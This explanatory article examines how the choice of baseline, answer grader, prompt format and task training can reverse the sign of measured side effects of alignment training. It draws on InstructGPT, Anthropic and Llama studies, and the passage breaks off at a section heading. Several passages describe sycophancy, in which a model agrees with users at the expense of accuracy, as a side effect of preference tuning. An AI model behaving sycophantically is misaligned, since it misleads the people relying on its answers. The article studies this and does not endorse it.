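# How evaluation choices change the measured side effects of alignment training

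## What a side-effect study compares, and how the sign of its result can change

Alignment training turns a large language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests. Developers show the model good responses and then train it toward responses that people prefer. Many studies report that the trained models lose some ability, produce less varied output, express confidence that doesn't match their accuracy, and agree with users too easily. These are side effects, meaning changes in something the training was not meant to affect.

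A researcher infers a side effect of alignment training by testing a model that had the training and one that did not, then subtracting one score from the other. Whether the difference is a loss or a gain can depend on the wording of the prompt, the program that grades the answers, or the model used for comparison.

### From base model to aligned model

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009.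 Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base, answers in two sentences and stops. Both models give the correct answer, but the text around it differs, and a grading program can be far more sensitive to that difference than a human reader is.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on example requests paired with good responses. Developers leave the request's tokens out of the training objective, so the model learns to write responses rather than requests. They also wrap each example in a chat template, which uses special tokens and role labels to mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples at this step, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

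Preference tuning follows. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it treats the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores counts. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward high-scoring responses, under a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The training maximizes the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. A small β lets the model chase reward more freely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective from the preference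 pairs themselves, with no separate reward model.

The reward is a stand-in for quality. If raters like long or flattering answers, training can also push the model toward length and flattery, which is one reason to expect side effects.

Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, for instance to mathematics problems. RLVR differs from RLHF because it doesn't use human preferences, though both use the same reinforcement learning machinery. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, with the model released after each stage. Most developers release less. Anyone who compares a base model with a finished commercial assistant measures the combined effect of all the stages, and may credit alignment with an improvement in mathematics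 that came from RLVR.

### The four alleged costs

The alignment tax is a loss of capability. According to the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, there is a performance tax on a capability if the unaligned model performs at level Z and the aligned model at a lower level Z′. (The essay also counts development effort and delay as taxes, but these don't affect a model's scores.) The unaligned model is the baseline, and the tax is negative if the aligned model performs better, which the essay says developers have seen on several benchmarks. The essay also proposes measuring the tax in extra computation. If the aligned model regains level Z only when it generates two answers every time and keeps the better one, the tax is 100%. A small loss of accuracy can therefore be a large tax in computation.

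Diversity loss means that the aligned model's outputs resemble each other more. For example, a model asked for ten stories may write ten variations on one story. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that the standard objective, reward minus a KL penalty, can only describe a target with a single peak. If that is right, the narrowing is inherent to the method, and better engineering of the same method won't remove it.

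Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, while an overconfident one is right less often. Miscalibration can be hard to distinguish from a loss of diversity. For example, when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, OpenAI's GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, where a fair draw would give each number 10%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) classifies this as miscalibration, though many readers would call it lost diversity, and argues that a whole range of failures belongs in the same category.

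Sycophancy is agreeing with or deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the usual explanation: people tend to prefer polite and validating responses, even to factual questions, so the reward model learns to score agreeable text higher, and optimization then produces more of it. This is a good reason to expect sycophancy from preference tuning, but whether a particular model is more sycophantic than its base model still has to be measured.

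### The claim as a difference

Every one of these claims has the same form:

D(p) = M(aligned, p) − M(baseline, p).

M is the metric, a model's score on the test, and p is the protocol, the full set of choices in the evaluation. A negative D(p) means the model got worse if M counts something good, such as correct answers, but a positive D(p) means it got worse if lower is better, as with the rate at which a model gives up a right answer under pressure.

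The formula spells out the metric and the baseline because they are easy to overlook, but the researcher chooses both, so they belong to p as well. The choices are these:

- the baseline: the base model, the instruction-tuned model before preference tuning, or a model that received equal further training of another kind;
- the tasks, and how many questions each contributes;
- the prompt, including any worked examples in it and whether the chat template surrounds it;
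- the sampling: how many answers each model produces per question, and how much randomness goes into them;
- the grader, which may be a person, another language model, or an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the text so that it can be scored;
- the metric: accuracy, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, some measure of variety or of calibration;
- the statistics: how the study averages, and how large a gap it requires before it reports a difference.

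In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), for example, the alignment-focused model scores 0.762 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the baseline scores 0.715, so D(p) = +0.047. Results on other benchmarks are similar, and the paper reports no evidence that capability declined. The baseline is a second model trained with the same amount of computation, so D(p) measures a different effect than it would if the baseline were the pretrained base model.

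A sign reversal occurs when D(p) and D(q) have opposite signs for two defensible protocols p and q. A protocol is defensible if a competent researcher could have justified it in advance as a way to measure the property in question. This excludes protocols that guarantee failure, such as testing a model in a language it never learned. Social scientists face the same problem and study it with multiverse analysis, which, as *Visualizing vastness* describes it, estimates one target under every reasonable combination of analytical decisions. *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty* uses the term "Janus pattern", after the two-faced Roman god, for cases where such variations give statistically significant estimates in both directions.

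The sign of a result can also change by chance. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points for most post-training evaluations of reasoning models, with the evaluation setup unchanged. If two independent scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.1. Chance is therefore enough to explain a half-point loss becoming a half-point gain on such a test.

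### Three causes of a reversal

When chance isn't the answer, there are three candidates left, and a single pair of studies can involve more than one of them.

Measurement error may affect one model more than the other. Both protocols are then meant to measure the same quantity, the difference that the study claims to measure (the estimand), but at least one measures it incorrectly. Epidemiologists have studied this problem, which they call differential misclassification, since the 1950s. A diagnostic test that errs more often in one group than in another distorts the comparison between the groups. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies the algebra to language models, with prompt conditions in place of the groups. The same algebra applies to a comparison of two models.

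Alternatively, the two protocols measure different quantities under one name. One researcher takes a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, another from the percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. Both call the result calibration. Alignment training could worsen the token probabilities and improve the written percentages, and the two researchers would then report opposite signs even if both measured accurately. Further analysis of the data won't settle which of them measured true calibration because, in the words of the statistics textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026), "A dataset does not determine its own estimand". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that whoever interprets a score has to connect it to the theoretical quantity it is supposed to measure. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak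 and Kurban (2026) therefore avoided comparing figures across papers whose protocols differed in a way that changed the estimand.

The effect itself may also differ between conditions. Suppose that alignment training makes a model better at answering bare questions and worse at picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A test without examples would then show a gain and a test with examples would show a loss, even with the same tasks and perfect grading. Medical statisticians distinguish two kinds of difference between groups. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls it a quantitative interaction when a treatment helps every group of patients but some more than others, and a qualitative interaction when it helps one group and is useless or harmful in another. The drug tamoxifen shows a quantitative interaction, because it helps breast cancer patients whether or not their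 tumours carry oestrogen receptors, but helps them more if they do. The sign of an effect reverses only in a qualitative interaction where the treatment harms one group, not where it is merely useless to that group.

If two studies report opposite signs because of measurement error, one of them is wrong, since the true difference has only one sign. If they measured different quantities, each can be right about its own, and the mistake is to write that alignment "harms calibration" without saying which quantity was measured. If the effect depends on conditions, both studies are right, and an honest summary names the conditions. Averaging the two results would be worse than reporting either one, because the average may not describe any situation that users encounter.

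A reversal therefore shows that the claim is incomplete as worded, but doesn't by itself discredit a body of research. The fix may be a better grader, a more precise name for what was measured, or an added condition.

### An invented example of measurement error

In a hypothetical test, a base model answers 70% of the questions correctly and an aligned model answers 65%, so alignment training has lowered accuracy by five points. An answer extractor searches each output for a fixed phrase followed by the answer, and marks the output wrong if it finds no match. The aligned model, which tends to write tidy responses, puts 98% of its answers in the expected place, while the base model does so for 60%. We assume that, for each model, the extractor is as likely to find a right answer as a wrong one.

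| | Base model | Aligned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 65% | −5.0 points |
| Answers the extractor can read | 60% | 98% | +38.0 points |
| Measured score | 42.0% | 63.7% | +21.7 points |

The measured scores are the products 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and 0.65 × 0.98 = 0.637, so a true loss of 5 points appears as a gain of 21.7 points.

Adding more questions would not correct the error. With 1,000 questions, and the two scores treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 17 to 26 points. With 10,000, the interval would be narrower but still centered on the same wrong number. The usual check on the grader would also cause little concern. The grader misjudges 28% of the base model's outputs and 1.3% of the aligned model's, so it is right about 85% of the time on an equal mixture of the two. Crayton's main warning is against validating a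 scorer with one pooled figure and then using it for a comparison.

The general form shows what has to go wrong. Let a be a model's true accuracy, s the share of its right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader also accepts. Then

measured score = a·s + (1 − a)·f.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this equation, in slightly different notation, for language models that grade other models' answers. If s and f are the same for both models, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (s − f). A grader that makes errors at the same rates for both models therefore shrinks the difference but can't reverse it, provided that it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Had the extractor read only 60% of the answers from each model, the scores would have been 42.0% and 39.0%, a loss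 of three points instead of five. A reversal requires error rates that differ between the models. In the example, f is zero for both models, and s is 0.60 for the base model and 0.98 for the other. The test would have shown a loss only if the base model had put more than 91% of its answers in the right place (0.98 × 65/70).

This matters particularly for alignment research because the training changes the form of the answers as well as their content. Two base models of similar size may well give about equally untidy answers, but a base model and the aligned model trained from it seldom do, so the grader's errors tend to affect one score more than the other and distort the difference between them. The size of the problem depends on the test, but Lambert mentions formatting choices that reduce a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

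Under the independence assumption, dividing each score by the share of readable answers recovers the true accuracies of 70% and 65%. Real outputs may violate that assumption. Suppose the base model's readable answers are mostly to easy questions, and it is right on 80% of them, while its overall accuracy is still 70%. The same division now gives 80%, so the five-point loss looks like fifteen. Corrections that use error rates estimated on a different model carry a similar risk. Fiedler found a case in which estimating a judge's error rates for one model and applying them to two turned a positive true difference into a confidently negative estimate.

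The 21.7-point difference is an error if the study set out to measure how many questions the model can answer, because the extractor missed correct answers that were in the wrong place. But a company that feeds a model's output straight into other software can't use those answers. For that company, the aligned model really is better by 21.7 points, and the extractor is a good measure of how many usable answers the model delivers in that format. This result conflicts with the first figure only because the two measure different quantities under the same name. A study therefore has to state its target quantity before it chooses a protocol, or readers can't tell whether a surprising result is a mistake.

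### Why the sign matters more than the size

Developers run these comparisons to decide whether to keep a stage of training, which of two datasets to use, or whether a side effect needs a remedy. Most of these decisions depend first on whether the difference is a gain or a loss. A developer who believes the loss is three points when it is five will still look for a way to reduce it, perhaps by mixing pretraining text into the alignment stage, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A developer who measures a gain of 21.7 points when there is really a loss has no reason to look for a remedy, and releases the model with the loss uncorrected.

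The opposite mistake, reporting a tax that is only an artifact of the grader, also does harm. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that taxes hinder the adoption of alignment techniques, because customers who care about a capability can move to a competitor whose model is less aligned and scores higher. A false tax would discourage use of the technique as much as a real one.

Research on choosing training data also puts the sign of a difference ahead of its size. Developers often train two small models on two candidate datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the better small one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) scores this procedure by its decision accuracy, which is the share of dataset pairs for which the difference between the small models has the same sign as the difference between the large ones. The size of the differences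 does not affect the score. The choice of metric can determine whether the procedure works. *DataDecide* (2025) reports that on code-writing tasks, comparing small models identified the better dataset hardly more often than chance when the researchers counted correct answers, but about 80% of the time when they used the probability that the models gave to the correct answer.

The size of the difference also matters when a developer weighs a side effect against a benefit. A developer who would accept a loss of two points for a safer model has a threshold of −2 rather than zero, so an error that moves the result from −3 to −1 changes the decision without changing the sign.

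## Which model serves as the baseline

Changing the baseline can turn a loss into a gain even if the aligned model, the test and the grader stay the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives scores on SQuADv2, a test in which a model answers questions about a paragraph and earns up to 100 points for how closely its words match a reference answer. OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 59.85. GPT-3, the base model it came from, scored 64.30, and a version of GPT-3 with only instruction tuning scored 57.67. Alignment training therefore appears to lower the score by 4.5 points if the baseline is GPT-3, or raise it by 2.2 if the baseline is the instruction-tuned version.

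Both baselines are valid. Subtracting GPT-3's score measures the combined effect of everything OpenAI did after pretraining, while subtracting the instruction-tuned model's score comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning.

### What each comparison measures

| Baseline | What the difference measures | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Everything done after pretraining | All the training stages and their data |
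| Base model with a helpful prompt | What training adds beyond a good prompt | The effect of training and the quality of the prompt |
| SFT model | Preference tuning and any later stage | The method and the extra data and computation |
| Earlier preference-tuned model | The change from one version to the next | Every change in the recipe between versions |
| Run matched in compute and data | The one ingredient that differs | Little, if the match is good |

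The prompted base model belongs on the list of baselines because a base model can often do a task once the prompt makes the task clear. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, so prompting alone closed part of the gap.

Developers preparing a release often use the previous version as the baseline, since they want to know whether anything got worse. This comparison misses any side effect that both versions share. If alignment training lowered both versions' translation scores by five points, the difference between them is zero.

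Two versions of a model also tend to differ in several ways at once. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested "online" training, in which they kept collecting fresh human feedback on their newest models. People preferred the online model to an earlier RLHF model, but it had also received about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two new models with identical settings and equally large datasets. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection, and the other used about 15,000 from each of three sources, including the online one. People still preferred the model with online data, and neither the amount of data nor the settings could explain that preference.

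### Small models lost and large models gained

Anthropic's earliest measurements of an alignment tax involved hardly any training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, "aligned" their models with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though the prompt were present. If C is the prompt and X is ordinary text, the training minimizes

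KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) ),

the divergence between the original model's predictions with the prompt and the new model's predictions without it.

The baseline for the prompted model was the same model without the prompt, so the two had identical weights. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse on two tests of Python programming, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. Whenever Askell and colleagues added the prompt, they also rewrote the test question as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, so the results measure the combined effect of the prompt and the dialogue format.

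Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of the same sizes, averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion, and found a similar pattern. Small models suffered what they call severe alignment taxes, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and performed about as well as before when it did. The researchers warned that extrapolating from small models alone could be misleading. They also noted that they had collected the human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited the large models better, which would explain part of the apparent effect of size.

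Bai and colleagues started their reinforcement learning from context-distilled models, so comparing their "RLHF" models with the plain language model also measures the effect of distillation. Given Askell and colleagues' results, the distillation could account for some of the losses in small models.

Bai and colleagues' programming results reverse with the choice of baseline. They took models they had already trained on Python code, gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, and tested them on HumanEval, which runs a model's code to check that it works. They compared the models using the best sampling settings they found for each. The largest RLHF model beat the code model it came from, whether each had one attempt per problem or a hundred. But giving the code model a prompt that described a helpful assistant and included a couple of coding examples improved it more than RLHF had.

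The RLHF model thus performs better than the bare code model but slightly worse than the prompted one. The second result matters to a developer who would never deploy the code model without a prompt. Researchers have no fixed boundary between the untreated model and the treatment, and a prompt of this kind was the alignment method in 2021 but part of the baseline in 2022.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method of collecting those answers probably favored a model that follows instructions. The result is good evidence that RLHF didn't cause a large general loss of exam knowledge in GPT-4. It doesn't rule out losses on particular exams, since gains on others could cancel them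 in the average, and it doesn't measure performance on tasks unlike exams.

### The InstructGPT losses by stage

Ouyang and colleagues reported enough models to show where some of the losses appear. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
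| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 41.60 |
| French to English | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Plain RLHF scored below GPT-3 on all five tests, by more than 20 points on SQuADv2. To reduce the losses, OpenAI added ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning stage. The training then maximized

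average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z),

where π is the model in training, π_SFT is the model it started from, and z is a piece of pretraining text. The bracket is the usual reward with its penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well, and OpenAI set its weight γ to 27.8. The models that OpenAI called InstructGPT are the ones in the last column.

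Strengthening the penalty β, a simpler approach, didn't work. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value, but this didn't recover the losses on DROP and SQuADv2, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty only restrains the model on responses to customers' prompts, which are not much like these benchmarks, while the pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

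Using the SFT model as a second baseline changes the interpretation of the DROP and QuAC results. On DROP, InstructGPT scored 12.3 points below GPT-3, but the SFT model was already 11.7 points below, so only 0.6 points of the decline appeared after SFT. On QuAC, InstructGPT came within a point of GPT-3 because a 3.6-point loss after SFT offset the SFT model's 2.7-point gain.

These figures still don't give the exact effect of each stage, because OpenAI didn't start reinforcement learning from the SFT model in the table. OpenAI trained the reported SFT model on 16 passes through the example responses, but trained the starting model for RLHF on only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Subtracting the SFT column from the RLHF columns therefore gives the effect of reinforcement learning plus the difference between the two instruction-tuned models.

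The HellaSwag comparison also lacks a baseline. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 2.6 points, but during reinforcement learning it was also trained on about two million additional pieces of pretraining text (eight for each of 256,000 training episodes). The table doesn't include a GPT-3 model further trained on the additional text without human feedback, which would have shown whether the gain came from human feedback or from more pretraining. This control would have needed little computation, since the reinforcement learning stage used under 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining.

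Even with the same baseline, the measured effect depends on when training stops. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long as usual, it began above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below it on both, so the comparison would have shown a gain early in training and a loss by the end.

### A baseline matched in compute

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* uses a much closer baseline. Its two main models start from the same point and use the same amount of computation. The baseline trains entirely on OpenAI's standard data. For the other model, the researchers replace 5% of that data with conversations in which the model is rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction.

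The model with the replaced data scored higher on GPQA, as described earlier. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests realistic software engineering, it scored 0.305 against 0.234, a gain of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.4). It gained 4.8 points on competition mathematics and 1.2 on instruction following, but both intervals include zero.

A pretrained base model couldn't have revealed this. Reinforcement learning on standard data may change a coding score by far more than seven points, and both models had plenty of it. Against a base model, a real loss from the replaced 5% could disappear under a large gain from the other 95%. The matched run removes the shared part. If A is the score of the model with the new data, C the score of the matched run, and S the score of the model from which both started, then

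A − C = (A − S) − (C − S).

The starting model's score, S, cancels when the two runs are compared, which is both the strength and the limit of the design. If the starting model had scored 0.80 on GPQA (an invented figure), both runs would have lost ability, but the difference between them would still be +0.047. The result is evidence that OpenAI could swap in the alignment data without a measured loss on these tests, but not that alignment training as a whole causes no loss, because any loss from the standard mixture appears in both scores.

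To separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations, the researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health tests, whereas the model with the beneficial-trait reward improved significantly on seven. So the reward, not just the new topics, produced those gains. Because this comparison covers only alignment and health, it doesn't show why the software engineering score rose.

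That rise is large for a 5% change in data about a different topic, and it is worth replicating. The paper's error bars reflect variation among test samples, not how much two training runs with the same recipe would differ by chance.

For one experiment, the same study uses a less closely matched baseline, a model from before reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their other behavior deteriorated. On a set of alignment questions scored from 0 to 1, the baseline lost 0.46 points, while the beneficial-trait model lost only 0.07. Because the two models differ by the entire reinforcement learning stage, the researchers acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced the same resistance.

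### Released pairs and intermediate checkpoints

Outside researchers can rarely arrange a matched training run, so they usually compare a base model with the "instruct" model that the same company released alongside it. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each model received data from the rising part of a simulated epidemic and forecast a range of possible values for new infections up to 210 steps ahead. In the simulation, a public health measure eventually brought infections down.

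At the longest forecast range, the instruct model's error was at least ten times the base model's on 41% of the epidemics at the smaller model size and on 63% at the larger. The researchers found no such damage on series that grew in a straight line without a crash. Both models in a pair have the same size and pretraining, so something in the later training evidently made the epidemic forecasts worse.

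Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate RLHF from broader post-training, which typically includes instruction tuning, preference tuning, new data on mathematics or code, and practice with a chat template. Any of these could make a model extrapolate growth more aggressively. Training on worked mathematics problems, for instance, might encourage it to fit a clean exponential curve without any contribution from human preferences. The finding is useful for choosing between the two models for forecasting, but it is only preliminary evidence about the effect of RLHF.

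Open checkpoints make it possible to follow up such leads. The Allen Institute for AI has released them for Tülu 3 as well as for Olmo 3. With B for the base model and S, D and R for the models after SFT, DPO and RLVR, the total change splits into

R − B = (S − B) + (D − S) + (R − D).

If the forecasts deteriorate between B and S, preference tuning can't be the cause. Researchers have used such checkpoints to find the stage at which output diversity falls.

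Tülu 3 provides another check because it was trained from the same Llama 3.1 base models as Meta's instruct models. If Tülu 3 and Meta's model both forecast worse than their shared base, the cause is less likely to be something peculiar to Meta's data.

The sum is exact for the scores, but its terms depend on the order of training. D − S measures what DPO does to a model that has already had SFT, and DPO could affect a base model differently. Each stage also adds its own data and training steps. To attribute a change to the preference objective, a researcher would still need a comparison model that continued SFT for as long as DPO ran, ideally on the preferred responses from the same dataset.

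### The mode-collapse misattribution

Outsiders who don't know which training stages a model went through can attribute its behavior to the wrong one. In a well-known example from November 2022, a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong, about text-davinci-002, then a leading OpenAI model. Base models tend to continue a prompt in many different ways, but this model repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to some open-ended questions and strongly favored particular numbers when asked for a random one. The post mistakenly attributed this to RLHF.

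janus later added a correction at the top of the post, saying credible sources had indicated that text-davinci-002 was never trained with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation at the time described the training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had scored highest. The original explanation was reasonable, because OpenAI had published the InstructGPT paper that year and text-davinci-002 looked like a product of the same method.

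The correction didn't change the finding that the model's answers were repetitive, and the comparison with base models still supported the claim that something after pretraining had narrowed them. The mistake was attributing the narrowing to reinforcement learning. People's preferences may still have contributed without any reward model or reinforcement learning, because human ratings had helped to select the training data. The case is therefore good evidence that RLHF isn't necessary for a collapse of this kind, but it does little to show that RLHF is harmless to diversity.

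Researchers dispute whether base models are already sycophantic. If they are, a high rate of sycophancy in an aligned model doesn't by itself show that alignment training caused it.

### Equal task training

Even when the training stages are known, a stage may include training on questions like those in the test. Instruction data often contains exam questions and arithmetic problems, so an aligned model can beat its base model on a multiple-choice benchmark partly because it was trained on many multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this from contamination, in which the test's own questions leak into the training data. They don't consider training on similar questions improper, but it makes comparisons misleading when one model has had more of it.

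Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing any of them. They developed it mainly to compare older and newer models. The newer ones appeared to perform better for the same amount of pretraining computation, and most of that advantage vanished after the adjustment. For a base model and an aligned model, the adjusted difference is

M(T(aligned)) − M(T(base)),

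where T stands for the shared task training.

In an invented example, a base model scores 50% on a science exam and the aligned model scores 60%. After both train on the same practice questions, the base model scores 72% and the aligned model 70%, so the aligned model's ten-point lead becomes a two-point deficit. The scores before practice measure the models as people would receive them. The scores after practice come closer to measuring what each model can do once it has been trained for the exam, and they suggest that alignment training slightly reduced that ability while making the rest easier to use.

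Whether to adjust depends on which of these a study is meant to measure. Much of the purpose of instruction tuning is to make abilities available without further training, and the adjustment removes that benefit. The adjusted comparison would be a strange way to judge an assistant for people who will never fine-tune it, but it is the relevant one for a developer who plans to fine-tune the model on a specialized task.

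The adjustment also assumes that the same training helps both models equally, which may be false. In OpenAI's experiment with bad medical advice, the same kind of fine-tuning changed one model's answers about alignment far more than the other's. Practice questions could also have uneven effects. An aligned model might learn less from them because it can already handle the format, or because earlier training has made its behavior harder to change. The adjusted difference would then reflect both what the models could do before the training and how readily they learn from it.

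Task training can alter the behavior that a study of side effects is meant to measure. A few thousand terse practice answers may make an aligned model less talkative, less varied or less inclined to flatter, and the researcher would then be measuring a model that nobody uses. Giving models equal task training is best kept for measuring capability, with the unadjusted scores reported beside the adjusted ones so that readers can see how much of a gain comes from practice.

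## How the prompt is formatted in capability tests

Training on practice questions prepares a model for a test by changing its weights. A prompt can provide some of that preparation without training, but the same prompt seldom helps a base model and an aligned model equally.

Most capability tests use one of three kinds of prompt, and *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives typical wording for each. A zero-shot prompt consists of the question and the word "Answer:", with no worked examples. A chain-of-thought prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" instead, so the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt starts with several questions solved with their reasoning shown, then asks the new one. Researchers can use any of these with or without the model's chat template.

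For a base model, a natural continuation of a bare exam question is another exam question. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, put the labels "Q:" and "A:" around each question for this reason alone. Worked examples help much more, because after eight questions with solutions the likeliest next text is a ninth solution in the same form. An aligned model already treats a question as a request for an answer. But it learned to do so inside a chat template, and text without the role labels is unlike what it saw in training. (The template also affects how varied its outputs are, which complicates studies of diversity.)

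Aligned models should therefore do relatively well without examples, and base models should catch up when given some. The InstructGPT and Anthropic results described earlier fit this, since worked examples shrank or removed the aligned model's lead.

### A 33-point loss that shrinks to four

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found the opposite pattern. They tested eight base models and their aligned counterparts, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every question and got credit if at least one was right, a metric called Pass@20. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, they used chain-of-thought prompts with no examples and with eight. The table gives the aligned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points. The last column uses each model's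 higher score from the two prompts.

| Model pair | No examples | Eight examples | Better prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +7.4 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −3.0 |

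Without examples in the prompt, the aligned Llama3-70B scored 58.2% and its base model 90.8%. With eight examples, they scored 91.5% and 95.4%. In each of the three Qwen3 pairs, the model that scored higher without examples scored lower with them, but Qwen3-8B is the only one for which both differences are clearly larger than chance would produce on 1,319 questions.

When the prompt contained no examples, Munjal and colleagues found that the highest-scoring aligned model was the smallest. Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%, while Kimi-K2, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, scored 67.6%. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so something in the test probably kept the larger models' correct answers from counting or kept the models from reasoning normally. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that instruction-tuned models rely on particular prompting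 patterns rather than on intrinsic reasoning.

The second main test was MedCalc, a set of about a thousand clinical calculations such as risk scores and drug dosages. With a step-by-step prompt and no examples, the aligned Llama3-70B trailed its base model by 6.8 points and Kimi-K2 trailed by 6.1, but the aligned Qwen3-8B led by 4.8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2.8. DeepSeek-V3.1's lead depended on the prompt. The aligned model trailed by 22.1 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer and by 4.2 when it included one worked example.

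Several rows of the MedCalc tables look unreliable. In the step-by-step comparison, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven question categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Models from different developers would rarely agree so closely, so a copying error is likely. These two rows produce the largest deficits in the comparison, 22.6 and 33.1 points. With one worked example, the row for the base Qwen3-0.6B repeats every figure from the base Qwen3-8B's row without examples, so the aligned Qwen3-0.6B's apparent lead means little. The base scores are also the same in the direct-answer and step-by-step tables, which suggests that Munjal and colleagues ran the base models once and used the results twice. If so, DeepSeek's 25-point swing between those two prompts comes entirely from the aligned model.

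Without the two suspect pairs, the step-by-step comparison has four deficits of 6 to 12 points and two smaller leads. The result is still mixed, but much milder than in the full table.

### Prompt and decoding changed together

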